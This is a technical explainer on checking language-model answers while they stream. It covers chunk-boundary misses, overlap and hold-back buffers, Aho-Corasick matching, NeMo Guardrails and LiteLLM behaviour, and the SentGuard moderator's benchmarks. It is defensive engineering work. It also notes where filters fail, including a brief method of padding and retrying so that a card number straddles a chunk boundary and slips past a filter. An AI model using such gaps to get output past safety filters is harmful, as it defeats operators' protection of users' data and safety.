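# Checking AI output while it streams: content split across chunks, policy violations and forecasting where an answer is heading

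## How answers are streamed and what a checker can see

Streaming moderation means checking a language model's answer against a content policy while the model is still writing it. Chat products such as ChatGPT show an answer piece by piece, so a check must work on unfinished text to stop a harmful answer in time. Older content moderation mostly checked finished text, such as comments or forum posts, with classifiers trained on complete pieces of writing.

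Checking an answer while it streams can fail in two ways. The checker can miss a violation that is split across chunks, because no single chunk contains all of it. Keeping enough of the earlier text to read alongside each new chunk solves this. The checker can also pass a harmless beginning that leads to a harmful ending. Since the beginning breaks no rule, the checker can only wait for more text or predict where the answer is heading.

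### Writing one token at a time

A large language model writes in tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model takes the user's prompt and the prefix (everything it has written of the answer so far), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and appends it. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for the token at step $t$:

$$y_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

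At step $t$, the model has not yet generated the rest of the answer, so even a fast checker cannot read it. Each step normally involves random sampling, so the same prefix can lead to a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next.

OpenAI's streaming guide for developers shows a program receiving a joke about scientists and atoms in twelve pieces, most of them single words. A filter that searched each piece separately for the joke's phrase "make up everything" would never find it, although the user reads it on the screen. Many systems therefore check in chunks, which are runs of consecutive tokens or characters that the system checks, or releases to the user, as one piece. Longer chunks split phrases less often but don't eliminate the problem.

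### Why products send the text at once

Streaming shortens the wait before the user sees any of the answer. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), an Internet-Draft and so a work in progress, defines time to first token as the time between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. Without streaming, this equals the whole wait, since all the tokens arrive together. The draft's example pace of 50 milliseconds per token is 20 tokens a second, or about 900 English words a minute. At that pace, a 500-token answer takes 25 seconds to write, but with streaming it starts to appear as soon as the model has processed the prompt.

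Real waits can be shorter but still noticeable. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) reports that an AI tutor running on a campus's own machines took roughly 6 to 10 seconds to produce many of its full answers. Streaming shows the first words sooner but doesn't reduce the computing work needed for the full answer.

Xiao and Yang (2025), in *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, call streaming the norm in chat and give another reason to stream, which is that users can interrupt an answer that is going the wrong way. They also note that models write at a speed of the same order as human reading. A user who reads along has therefore probably read part of a bad passage by the time a late check removes it.

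### Where the moderator sits

A moderator is a separate classifier or rule that judges whether text breaks a content policy. A moderator that checks answers sits between the model and the user's screen. Many products also check the prompt before the model starts, which is easier because the prompt is complete when it arrives and the check only slightly delays the first token.

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches to checking the answer itself, full detection and partial detection. Full detection judges an answer only once it is complete. The moderator then has the full context, but the operator must either hold the answer back until the verdict, which loses the benefit of streaming, or show the text as it arrives and withdraw it if the verdict is bad. Showing the text early creates exposure, which is the violating text that the user has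 already received when the check reports it. If a 500-token answer becomes a violation at token 100 and the moderator runs at the end, the exposure is about 400 tokens, or 20 seconds of streaming at Gaikwad's pace.

Suppliers are fairly open about the risk that users may see violating text before a check catches it. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a documentation page for its Guardrails software, describes a default mode that withholds the output until every check has finished and a faster mode in which violating text may appear briefly. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* gives the same warning about the company's own toolkit. OpenAI's moderation guide notes that developers who request moderation scores with a streamed answer through its API receive them only after the full output is available. This is full detection, even if the user sees the answer as it streams.

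Partial detection judges the answer while it is unfinished, so that the system can stop it midway. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, describe the options as a schedule, a list of the token positions at which the moderator runs. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the two extreme schedules are

$$\Gamma_{\text{token}} = (1, 2, \dots, T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Gamma_{\text{response}} = (T)$$

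Running the checker at every token allows the earliest alarm, but it requires $T$ calls, and most of the judgments fall in the middle of a phrase, where Yu and colleagues expect unstable verdicts. Running it only at $T$ is the same as full detection. Most practical systems fall between the two. They still trade delay against exposure, but on a smaller scale, since they must either hold each chunk until its verdict or release it first.

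### What goes wrong when the text is incomplete

Suppose a policy forbids dangerous advice about medicines, and an answer arrives in two chunks, separated here by a vertical bar: "To treat the child's fever, give | four adult tablets every hour". The first chunk could come from any leaflet. The second gives a dose but doesn't say who it is for, and a moderator who saw only those words couldn't tell whether they were the end of a warning. This is boundary-spanning content because the danger lies in giving that dose to a child, and neither chunk contains both the child and the dose.

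Splitting a sentence between chunks can also cause a false alarm. "The doctor said never | take both tablets together" is sensible advice, but the words after the bar, read alone, are an instruction to take both tablets together.

In both sentences the moderator lacks text that the model has already written. The fix is to give it the whole prefix, or overlapping windows that include some of the preceding text. If the moderator has "To treat the child's fever, give" in view when the chunk mentioning the tablets arrives, it can still stop that chunk from reaching the user, provided the system holds the chunk until the moderator reaches a verdict. This takes more computation, since many moderators have to reprocess the earlier text at every check.

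An answer might have got as far as "Most parents give too little, so instead". Even with every word so far, a moderator can't tell whether the sentence will recommend measuring the dose by the child's weight or giving the four adult tablets. The answer hasn't broken any rule yet, though most readers would feel some unease about where it is heading. Trajectory detection means estimating from a prefix whether an answer is on its way to a violation, and a bigger window alone doesn't help with that.

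The two usual complaints about streaming moderators are that they block harmless text on sensitive subjects and that they miss harm. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes both to the lack of future tokens. This seems right for a moderator that keeps the entire prefix, since an answer that repeats bad advice to warn against it looks like bad advice until the warning comes. A moderator that reads chunks in isolation also lacks the earlier text. If the word "never" was in an earlier chunk, forecasting later tokens would not recover it.

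How much text a moderator needs depends on what it is looking for. To catch a fixed string, such as a blocked phrase or a card number in a known format, it needs to have the whole string in view at once. If the string's maximum length is known, so is the amount of text to keep. A meaning that depends on context has no such limit, because an answer may mention a child three paragraphs before it gives a dose. Where an answer is heading is not yet in the text, so the moderator can only estimate a probability. Whoever runs the system has trouble checking that estimate afterwards, because stopping the answer also removes the ending that would have shown whether the stop was right. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between asking whether a prefix has already become unsafe and asking how harmful its likely continuations are.

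### Counting hits, false alarms and delay

Published detectors report their results with a handful of measures. The invented counts below, for 1,000 answers, are enough to define most of them.

| | Moderator stops the answer | Moderator lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of violating answers that the moderator stops, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of stopped answers that really were violations, 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 combines the two as

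$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which gives 71% and drops sharply if either part is poor. Some papers compute a second F1 with the acceptable answers as the class to find (96% here) and report the plain average of both, the macro F1, which comes to 84%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable answers that the moderator stops, 45 of 900, or 5%.

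Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common violations are. If recall stays at 80% and the false alarm rate at 5%, but only one answer in a thousand is a violation, precision falls from 64% to below 2%. In 100,000 answers, the moderator would stop 80 violations and 4,995 acceptable answers. Li and colleagues' dataset is about 44% harmful. An F1 measured on such data is useful for comparing detectors, but it is a poor guide to how many of the stops in an ordinary chat product would be mistakes.

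Streaming also changes what counts as a false alarm. The moderator checks the same answer many times, and a single flag is enough to cut it off, so Yu and colleagues count a safe answer as wrongly flagged if the moderator flags it at any prefix. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tests a moderator, ResponseGuard, on answers fed to it one sentence at a time. It interrupted 95.0% of the harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text, but at the same threshold it also interrupted 28.5% of the benign answers. The threshold was chosen to favour early stops, and a stricter one would reduce these false alarms but catch fewer harmful answers.

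Fixing the false alarm rate makes such comparisons fairer. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% or at most 1% of a set of safe answers, and compared how many unsafe answers each detector caught. Their detector, ToRA, caught 83.6% of unsafe answers at the 5% limit and 59.5% at the 1% limit.

Detection delay is the number of tokens or sentences from the onset, where the answer first becomes a violation, to the alarm. If the onset is at token 40 and the alarm is at token 52, the delay is 12 tokens, or 0.6 seconds at 20 tokens a second. A moderator that forecasts can raise its alarm before the onset. If a moderator misses a violation entirely, there is no delay to measure, so a short median delay should be reported with recall. ToRA's median delay was 5 tokens on the 5% budget and 8.3 tokens on the 1% budget.

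The onset is harder to locate than the definition suggests. In the fever example, one annotator might choose "adult" and another "hour", and neither would be obviously wrong. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) labels the answer up to the end of each sentence in turn rather than labelling isolated tokens, which is coarser but easier to agree on. Kavumba and colleagues also work with sentences: an alarm is on time if it comes by the end of the sentence that the annotators marked, late if it comes afterwards, and a miss if it never comes. Yu and colleagues report the share of unsafe answers that a moderator catches within the first one, two, four or six sentences, counting from the start of the answer. On that measure, if an answer opens with three harmless sentences, detection looks slow even when the alarm comes as soon as the harm begins.

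Short delays are also easy to achieve on much of the available test data. The SingProbe report notes that most unsafe answers turn harmful near the start, so few examples have a long safe opening. In the 813 unsafe answers that Kavumba and colleagues use for timing, the marked sentence comes first in 91% of cases. A moderator can do well on such a set by stopping the answer at once when the prompt looks suspicious, without having to let several harmless paragraphs through and then detect where the answer turns harmful.

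## Blocked phrases and personal data cut in two by a chunk boundary

Some filters look only for exact patterns, such as card numbers, secret keys for online services or phrases that a company has banned. A chunk boundary can defeat even these filters, which should be easy to run on a stream because they don't have to judge meaning. A typical example is the content filter in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to many suppliers' models. The filter recognises email addresses, keys, keywords and card numbers such as 4532-1234-5678-9010, which is 19 characters with its hyphens. LiteLLM's documentation describes the filter's streaming mode as checking each chunk and doesn't mention keeping any earlier text.

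### How often a boundary cuts a pattern

Suppose each check reads $c$ new characters together with the last $o$ characters of the text before them. A pattern has $L$ characters, and its last character is the $r$-th new character of some chunk. The check on that chunk covers $r + o$ characters up to the end of the pattern, so it contains the whole pattern if $r + o \ge L$. Earlier checks stop before the pattern ends, and later checks start further along, so neither can do better. The check therefore fails for $r = 1, 2, \dots, L-o-1$. If the pattern is equally likely to end at any of the $c$ positions, the chance that no check contains it whole is

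$$P(\text{cut}) = \frac{L - o - 1}{c} \qquad \text{for } o + 1 \le L \le c + o$$

A shorter pattern always fits into one check, and a longer one never does.

In Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building assistants on top of language models, the setting `applyGuardrailInterval` determines $c$, the amount of new text in each check. Its default is 50 characters, according to AWS's reference page *StreamingConfigurations*. For a 19-character card number without overlap, the formula gives 18/50, or 36%. This assumes that Bedrock checks each chunk alone, which the page neither confirms nor rules out. The real chunks are also slightly longer, because 50 is a minimum. In the page's example, with the interval set to 3, the word "Agent" arrives as " Age" and "nt".

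The same calculation for four formats that LiteLLM's filter recognises, again with 50 new characters per check:

| Pattern | Length | No overlap | Overlap of 10 | Overlap of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US social security number | 11 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Card number with hyphens | 19 | 36% | 16% | 0% |
| AWS access key | 20 | 38% | 18% | 2% |
| GitHub access token | 40 | 78% | 58% | 42% |

Assuming a random position is reasonable for long answers but not for short, formulaic ones. After the opening "Your card number is ", the number occupies characters 21 to 39 and no chunk boundary splits it. A different standard opening could put it across a boundary every time. A user who wants to get a number past the filter can also ask for filler text before it and retry until one attempt works.

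Masking is harder when an answer contains several numbers, because the filter has to catch every one, whereas a filter that stops the answer needs to catch only one. If an answer contains three card numbers at unrelated positions, the chance that at least one is missed is $1 - 0.64^3$, or about 74%.

An overlap of $L-1$ characters reduces the probability to zero, as the table shows for the card number at an overlap of 18. The overlap has to suit the longest pattern on the list, so adding the GitHub token would raise it to 39. LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking* describes a related use of overlapping chunks. When LiteLLM passes text to Presidio, an open-source detector of personal data, LiteLLM splits any block above 500,000 bytes into overlapping chunks and merges the detections back onto the original text.

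Rechecking all the text so far as each chunk arrives also catches phrases split between chunks, but it takes more processing. Chen (2024), in *How we rewrote LLM Streaming to deal with validation failures*, explains that the Guardrails AI toolkit used to do this, checking A, then AB, then ABC as chunks A, B and C arrived. For an answer of ten equal chunks, that means processing 55 chunks' worth of text instead of 10. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* has an option to do this less often, scanning all the text so far at every fifth chunk. Amazon charges for the repeated text each time.

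### Holding back the start of a possible match

Overlap guarantees that the filter finds the card number, but it may find it too late. If the system released the previous chunk because the filter found nothing in it, up to 18 of the number's 19 characters may already be on the user's screen. To prevent this, the system has to hold back any text that could be the beginning of a match.

The simplest method is to hold back a fixed number of characters. vLLM, widely used software for running language models, does this for stop strings, which an application chooses to mark the end of an answer and usually doesn't want to display. Until the answer ends, vLLM holds back the newest characters, one fewer than the length of the longest stop string. For a card number this would be 18 characters, or four to five tokens of ordinary English. At 20 tokens a second, the display would run about a quarter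 of a second behind the model. That delay seems small, but for a banned sentence of 200 characters it would be around two and a half seconds.

A better method holds back only text that matches the start of a pattern and releases the rest. *Efficient String Matching* (Aho and Corasick, 1975) describes a tool for this, a program that finds any number of keywords in a single pass through a text.

Before any text arrives, the program builds a tree from the keywords. Each keyword spells out a path from a start state, and keywords with the same beginning share the first part of their path. Every state therefore stands for a string, namely the letters on the way to it. Aho and Corasick use the keywords "he", "she", "his" and "hers", which need ten states. The program then reads the text one character at a time:

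1. If a branch of the tree continues with the new character, the program moves along it.
2. If no branch does, it follows a "failure" link to the longest ending of its current string that also begins a keyword, and tries again from there. From "she" the link leads to "he".
3. If the state it reaches completes one or more keywords, it reports them.

To continue across a chunk boundary, the program only has to store the number of its current state. If the word "ushers" arrives as "ush" and "ers", the match proceeds like this:

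| Chunk | Character | State | String it stands for | Keywords found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | 0 | (empty) | |
| 1 | s | 3 | s | |
| 1 | h | 4 | sh | |
| 2 | e | 5 | she | she, he |
| 2 | r | 8 | her | |
| 2 | s | 9 | hers | hers |

Neither chunk contains "she", but the program finds it on the first character of the second chunk because it resumes from state 4 instead of the start. There is no branch from "she" for the "r" that follows, so the program drops back to "he" and moves on to "her".

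The same table shows what to hold back. Aho and Corasick prove that after $j$ characters the current state stands for

$$\text{the longest suffix of } a_1 a_2 \dots a_j \text{ that is a prefix of some keyword}$$

where $a_1 a_2 \dots a_j$ is the text so far. Any match still in progress must begin inside that suffix, so everything before it is safe to release. At the end of the first chunk, the system can show "u" and must hold "sh". A filter that blocks all four keywords would stop at the "e", when the user has seen only the "u". A fixed buffer gives the same protection but always holds three characters, whatever they are. The automaton usually holds nothing, since in typical text it spends most of its time in the start state.

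The matcher is also fast, making fewer than $2n$ moves on a text of $n$ characters, however many keywords there are. In Aho and Corasick's test with 24 keywords, it used 0.21 hours of computing time, compared with 1.27 hours when searching for each keyword in turn.

According to its source code on docs.rs, *llm-tokenizer 1.4.0*, a library for converting between tokens and text, searches for stop strings with an Aho-Corasick automaton. But it rescans the end of a buffer called the "jail" instead of storing the automaton's state. One of its tests splits the stop string "Hello world" across two tokens and requires the library to hold "Hello" when the first arrives and stop when the second completes the match.

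### Patterns that don't stay the same length

Word boundaries complicate matching even for plain keywords. Librarians using Aho and Corasick's search program wanted "ion" to match "ions" but not "motion", so the program let them require a space or punctuation mark on either side. In a stream, splitting "motion" into "mot | ion" can create a false match, because a filter that reads only the second chunk treats "ion" as a separate word. A filter may also match "ion" at the end of a chunk before the next chunk turns it into "ionic". To avoid both errors, the filter has to keep one character before the pattern and wait for one after it.

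Many filters use regular expressions, a notation for sets of strings. LiteLLM's documentation gives the example `PROJECT-\d{6}`, which matches the word PROJECT, a hyphen and six digits, always 14 characters in total. A pattern for "password:" followed by anything up to the end of the line has no maximum length, so no overlap is sure to cover it. A matcher that carries its state between chunks can still detect it, although Aho and Corasick note that for an expression of length $r$ the fastest kind of automaton may need on the order of $2^r$ states. Deciding how much text to hold is harder, because the match stays open until the line ends. A proposal for the website software Drupal, marcus_johansson's *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time*, would let developers give a start pattern and a stop pattern and buffer the text between them. An operator would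 probably also want a limit, after which the system either releases the text or ends the answer.

A token can end partway through a character, since computers commonly store "é" as two bytes and most emoji as four. Spaces may also depend on the neighbouring tokens, which is why the decoder in *dynamo-llm 1.0.2*, also on docs.rs, keeps a small buffer of tokens until they form valid text. A filter should therefore run on the decoded text rather than on token numbers. The same phrase can also correspond to several token sequences, and a list containing only one of them would miss the others.

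Altered spacing is harder to handle. The model may write a card number with spaces, hyphens or nothing between the groups. A filter can ignore separators and look for sixteen digits, and an Aho-Corasick matcher can do this by staying in its current state whenever it reads a space or hyphen. But the digits may then span any number of characters, so a fixed buffer of 18 characters is no longer enough. The looser pattern also raises more false alarms, because it matches strings such as "2019 2020 2021 2022". It still misses a card number spelled out in words.

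### Masking text that is still arriving

Masking replaces the sensitive part with a placeholder and lets the rest of the answer continue. Delay is a bigger problem for masking than for blocking, because a late mask would have to change characters the user has already read, while a late block still keeps the end of a card number from appearing. Masking also requires finding where the sensitive part ends. When "Jane" arrives, the filter can't yet determine whether the next word is a surname that belongs under the same placeholder.

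Names have no fixed pattern, so detectors rely on the surrounding words. In the design Chen describes, each Guardrails AI validator collects chunks until it has enough context, instead of rechecking everything. He says checks for personal data need at most a sentence, while checks for politeness may need more because sarcasm can mislead them. When several validators need to rewrite the same passage, the system waits for all of them, so the wait depends on the one that needs the most context. Guardrails AI's *Handling Fix Results for Streaming in Guardrails* explains how the toolkit then merges their versions, and warns of errors where the replacements overlap.

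A bug in LiteLLM shows how a split placeholder can also cause trouble when personal data is being restored. LiteLLM can use Presidio to replace a user's name with a placeholder such as [PERSON] before the prompt reaches the model, and then restore the name in the answer. In March 2026, firestaerter3's *fix(presidio): handle Anthropic native SSE bytes in streaming unmask hook* reported that names were not restored in answers streamed in Anthropic's own format. LiteLLM's code expected its own chunk objects but received raw bytes and passed them on unchanged, so users saw placeholders instead of names.

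A placeholder can arrive in several pieces, so reading the bytes was not enough to fix this. The proposed code joined all the pieces of the answer, restored the names in one pass and sent the text as a single piece. One of its tests covered a split placeholder. Users who had switched this feature on lost streaming as a result, which firestaerter3 called unavoidable.

That seems too pessimistic. LiteLLM inserted the placeholders itself, so it has the complete list before the answer begins. The longest in its documentation's example, [PHONE_NUMBER], has 14 characters, so holding back 13 would be enough to restore it while the answer streams. The proposal also left answers in Anthropic's format unmasked, with only a warning in the log, even when an operator had asked LiteLLM to mask personal data in the model's output. firestaerter3 closed the proposal about two days later in favour of a broader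 one.

A later version of the repair fixed a bug that affects any masking code, streaming or not. firestaerter3 found that LiteLLM looked up the original values at positions measured in the masked text. Replacing the nine-digit phone number 034453334 with [PHONE_NUMBER] moves everything after it by five characters, so the next lookup returned the wrong letters. The fix used positions in the original text and worked through it from right to left.

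### Why matching strings doesn't catch meaning

A filter that keeps its state between chunks and uses a hold-back buffer can find every string on a finite list, wherever the chunks end. It can't reliably catch dangerous advice that can be worded in many ways, such as telling a parent to give a feverish child four adult tablets every hour. If the operator bans that exact sentence, the model could still write "two pills each half hour", and banning "adult tablets" would also block warnings not to give them to children.

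LiteLLM offers keyword lists for categories such as medical advice and self-harm, with exceptions for harmless phrases. Keyword rules for bias catch explicit language but may also flag legitimate discussion, according to LiteLLM's documentation, which suggests adding an AI-based check. An AI-based check has no $L$ to put into the formula, so the operator has to choose how much earlier text to include, with no guarantee that it is enough.

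## Where to cut the stream: NeMo Guardrails and SentGuard

An operator using an AI moderator on a stream has to decide how much new text to cover in each check and how much earlier text to reread. In NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding checks to language-model applications, both amounts are fixed settings. SentGuard, a moderator that Yu and colleagues presented in June 2026, rereads the whole answer so far each time the model finishes a sentence.

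### Two hundred tokens at a time, with fifty carried over

NeMo sets the amount of new text in each check with `chunk_size` and the amount of reread text with `context_size`. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives their defaults as 200 and 50 tokens. The first check covers tokens 1 to 200, the second 151 to 400, and the third 351 to 600. In the documented sequence, the user sees nothing until the first 200 tokens fill the buffer, which takes ten seconds at 20 tokens a second. By default, NeMo then shows each chunk before checking it, though an operator can reverse the order.

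The "tokens" that the buffer counts are pieces of text as they arrive from the model, according to NVIDIA's developer reference page *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer*. If a provider sends several tokens in each piece, a chunk will be longer than 200 tokens.

The formula for patterns cut by a chunk boundary, $(L - o - 1)/c$, also applies to tokens instead of characters. With $c = 200$ and $o = 50$, any span of up to 51 tokens fits whole within at least one check. A 100-token span is cut in 49 of 200 positions, or 24.5%, compared with 49.5% if NeMo carried nothing over. A span of more than 250 tokens never fits whole within a single check.

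The table gives the same figures for other settings. NVIDIA suggests the configuration in the first row for low latency and the one in the last row for maximum safety. The rows for 128 and 256 tokens assume the default context of 50 tokens.

| New tokens per check | Tokens carried over | Always seen whole, up to | 100-token span cut | Never seen whole, above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 21 tokens | 100% | 70 tokens |
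| 128 | 50 | 51 tokens | 38% | 178 tokens |
| 200 | 50 | 51 tokens | 24.5% | 250 tokens |
| 256 | 50 | 51 tokens | 19% | 306 tokens |
| 300 | 75 | 76 tokens | 8% | 375 tokens |

In its blog post on streaming, NVIDIA warns that chunks of 128 tokens reduce latency "but risk missing cross-chunk violations", and says that 200 to 256 tokens give the checks better context. The table supports this, but it also shows that larger chunks make cuts rarer without ruling them out. Only the overlap determines how long a span can be without any risk of being cut. Raising `context_size` from 50 to 99 would prevent any cut through a 100-token span, whatever the chunk size, but each check after the first would process 49 more tokens.

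A moderator can still catch a violation that is cut by a chunk boundary. With the default settings, even if the boundary falls in the worst place, one check still covers 75 consecutive tokens of a 100-token span, which may be enough for a moderator that judges meaning. The cut is a serious problem when the two halves of the violation are at opposite ends of the span, with harmless text in between.

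### Rereading the whole answer

The alternative is to give every check the whole prefix. For a 2,000-token answer, NeMo's defaults mean ten checks. The first reads 200 tokens and the other nine read 250 each, for a total of 2,450. If every check reread the whole prefix, the total would be

$$200 + 400 + \dots + 2{,}000 = 11{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

The gap widens quickly because the work of rereading the prefix grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. For a 10,000-token answer, the totals are 255,000 tokens with rereading the whole prefix and 12,450 without it. A moderator that is a language model can avoid much of this work by storing its computations for text it has already read, if its software supports this.

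Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, measured how long rereading takes for pattern rules. On 16,384 characters arriving in chunks of 64, rereading everything took a median of 96.6 milliseconds, while a matcher that carried its state between chunks took 30.2. With chunks of 512 characters, rereading was faster, at 12.4 milliseconds against 29.4, because ordinary search software is quick and had far fewer passes to make. Rereading is therefore practical when checks are infrequent.

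The extra reading means that the moderator's input still includes the beginning of the answer. Suppose an answer opens with "These instructions are for a four-year-old" and, at token 420, recommends four adult tablets every hour. NeMo's third check starts at token 351, so it covers the dose but not the sentence giving the child's age. Similarly, if "never" appears only at the start of a 500-token list of warnings, a later check can miss it, and the remaining items then look like instructions.

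The user's question sometimes contains the missing fact. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemoguardrails.rails.llm.llmrails* shows that in version 0.21.0 of the toolkit, each check receives the latest user message, the current window of the answer and any background data the application has supplied. That helps if the latest message is "How much should I give my four-year-old?", but not if the user mentioned the child two messages earlier and now asks only "How much should I give?"

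Rereading also gives the moderator another chance to check text that it misjudged or never processed. In the same version of the code, when certain errors occurred while several checks ran in parallel, NeMo logged the problem and continued the stream. The next window would include only the last 50 tokens of the affected chunk, so the other 150 would never be checked. If the moderator reread the whole prefix, the next successful check would cover those too. NeMo has since partly fixed this. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0, streaming checks in IORails, one of the toolkit's two engines, now block the answer when a check itself fails.

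Pattern rules can take earlier text into account without rereading it. Each of Frost's rules consists of two patterns, and the system stops the answer once both have appeared anywhere in it. For example, a rule could pair a child's age with an adult dose. The matcher records the first pattern when it appears and can match the second many paragraphs later. Frost compared two implementations with a version that rescanned the whole prefix and found no disagreement across a total of about 200,000 test cases.

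The verdict can still depend on where a chunk ends, because the matcher doesn't check whether the last word is complete. If a chunk ends with "shape", a rule that looks for that word can stop the answer even if the next chunk starts with "s" and makes the word "shapes". This is a reason to cut at natural pauses in the text instead of after a fixed number of tokens.

### Checking at the end of each sentence

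SentGuard follows this approach, and each check covers the user's question and everything the model has written so far in reply. The instructions tell SentGuard to judge the answer, not the question, and warn that the answer may be incomplete. SentGuard outputs "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", followed by a short record of the risk level and the type of violation. Because the verdict comes first, the system can act on it before SentGuard has written the rest.

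The system releases a chunk to the user only after SentGuard has approved it. So that the model doesn't have to wait, SentGuard checks each chunk while the model writes the next one and the user reads the previous one. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 36 milliseconds per check. An average chunk has about 10 tokens and takes half a second to write at 20 tokens a second, so the check normally finishes well before the next chunk is ready.

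They estimated the total delay by replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds per answer, while the staggered version added 36 milliseconds, the time taken by the last check. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a chunk slightly faster than it can be checked, but the staggered version still added only about a tenth of a second.

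Longer answers would be harder to check. In chunks of 10 tokens, a 2,000-token answer needs 200 checks. If the moderator rereads the whole prefix each time, it processes 201,000 tokens, about 18 times the total for chunks of 200. It would have to reuse its earlier computations to keep each check short. Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, and an answer of this length plus its question is around that limit.

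### The StreamSafe training data

A classifier trained only on complete answers may judge fragments badly. Yu and colleagues therefore built StreamSafe, a dataset of about 61,500 examples, of which 8,900 are complete conversations and 52,600 are partial ones. It covers eight categories of harm, including violence, self-harm, disclosure of personal data and copyright violation. Some of the conversations come from Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset. For the rest, Yu and colleagues asked language models simulated harmful questions and collected both safe and unsafe answers. These pairs are useful because a moderator can't judge them correctly from the question alone.

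For each unsafe answer, the labels identify the earliest sentence that contains unsafe material. Take an answer of ten chunks whose fifth chunk is the first to break the policy. The dataset would contain these prefixes:

| Prefix ends at chunk | Label |
|---|---|
| one chosen at random from 1 to 3 | safe |
| 4 | safe |
| 5, 6 and 7 | unsafe |
| 10 (the complete answer) | unsafe |

A safe answer contributes one early prefix and the complete text, both with the label "safe".

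SentGuard started as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model with four billion parameters. Yu and colleagues trained it first on complete conversations and then on a mixture of complete and partial ones, minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sent}}, \qquad \lambda = 4$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ measures the error on complete answers and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sent}}$ the error on prefixes. With $\lambda = 4$, errors on prefixes count four times as much. The training took two hours on a single graphics processor.

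The labels train SentGuard to find where a violation begins. The prefix that ends just before that point is labeled "safe", even though the answer is about to turn harmful. SentGuard's design therefore addresses content split across chunks but not forecasting where an answer is heading. The "uncertain" verdict is a slight exception, because it is meant for prefixes with warning signs but incomplete evidence, and the streaming tests count it as an alarm.

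### Results on five benchmarks

Yu and colleagues call the share of unsafe answers flagged within the first $k$ sentences Det@k, and the share of safe answers flagged at any prefix SFPR, the streaming false positive rate. Their third measure, MFDS or mean first detection sentence, is the average position of the first flag:

$$\text{MFDS} = \frac{1}{|U_{\text{det}}|} \sum_{j \in U_{\text{det}}} f_j$$

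where $U_{\text{det}}$ is the set of unsafe answers that the moderator flags at some point and $f_j$ is the number of the sentence at which it first flags answer $j$.

Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, with an MFDS of 1.72 and an SFPR of 7.41%. The comparison included five open moderators, including Qwen3Guard-Stream, which judges each token as it arrives. It also included two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, prompted for a safety verdict. The figures below are plain averages of the published results for the five benchmarks.

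| Moderator | Det@2 | SFPR |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 73.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 58.1% | 11.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 53.6% | 9.0% |

Among the other moderators, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen had the best average MFDS, at 3.3. On complete answers, however, the leading moderators were almost level, with average F1 scores of 88.7% for SentGuard, 88.5% for Qwen3Guard and 88.3% for WildGuard. SentGuard's advantage therefore seems to come from how it handles unfinished text rather than from being better at detecting harmful content in general.

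Most of SentGuard's lead in Det@2 comes from two of the five benchmarks. On WildGuardTest, it caught 88.7% of unsafe answers within two sentences, while no other moderator caught more than 71.5%. Stopping early on that benchmark saved an average of about 450 tokens per unsafe answer. On StreamSafe's own test set, SentGuard caught 89.8%. LlamaGuard3 came next with 74.8%, but it also flagged 59% of the safe answers. On the other three benchmarks, SentGuard was only one to three points ahead of the next best moderator.

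SentGuard has an advantage on StreamSafe because it was trained on examples from the same collection process as the test examples. Without that benchmark, its average Det@2 barely changes, at 90.7%, but its SFPR rises to 8.1%. That is slightly above LlamaGuard4's 7.7%, although LlamaGuard4 caught only 65% of unsafe answers within two sentences. SentGuard's false alarms range from 4.5% of safe answers on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF.

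MFDS leaves out the answers that a moderator never flags, so missing the hard cases can make a moderator look faster. A moderator that flags six of ten unsafe answers at the first sentence and misses the other four has an MFDS of 1. If it also caught those four at the tenth sentence, its MFDS would rise to 4.6. Det@k doesn't have this problem, but it counts any early alarm as a success, including one raised before the answer has broken a rule. StreamSafe records where each violation begins, so Yu and colleagues could have reported the delay from that point and the share of premature alarms, but they report neither.

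### Are sentences the better unit?

Yu and colleagues present sentences as the right compromise between judging every token and judging only the complete answer. This is plausible, but their main experiment doesn't test it. Every moderator received the answers sentence by sentence, so the results compare the moderators on those prefixes but don't show whether SentGuard would do worse with a cut every ten tokens. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the only moderator built to judge single tokens, also had one of the lowest false alarm rates, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that token-level moderators raise frequent false alarms.

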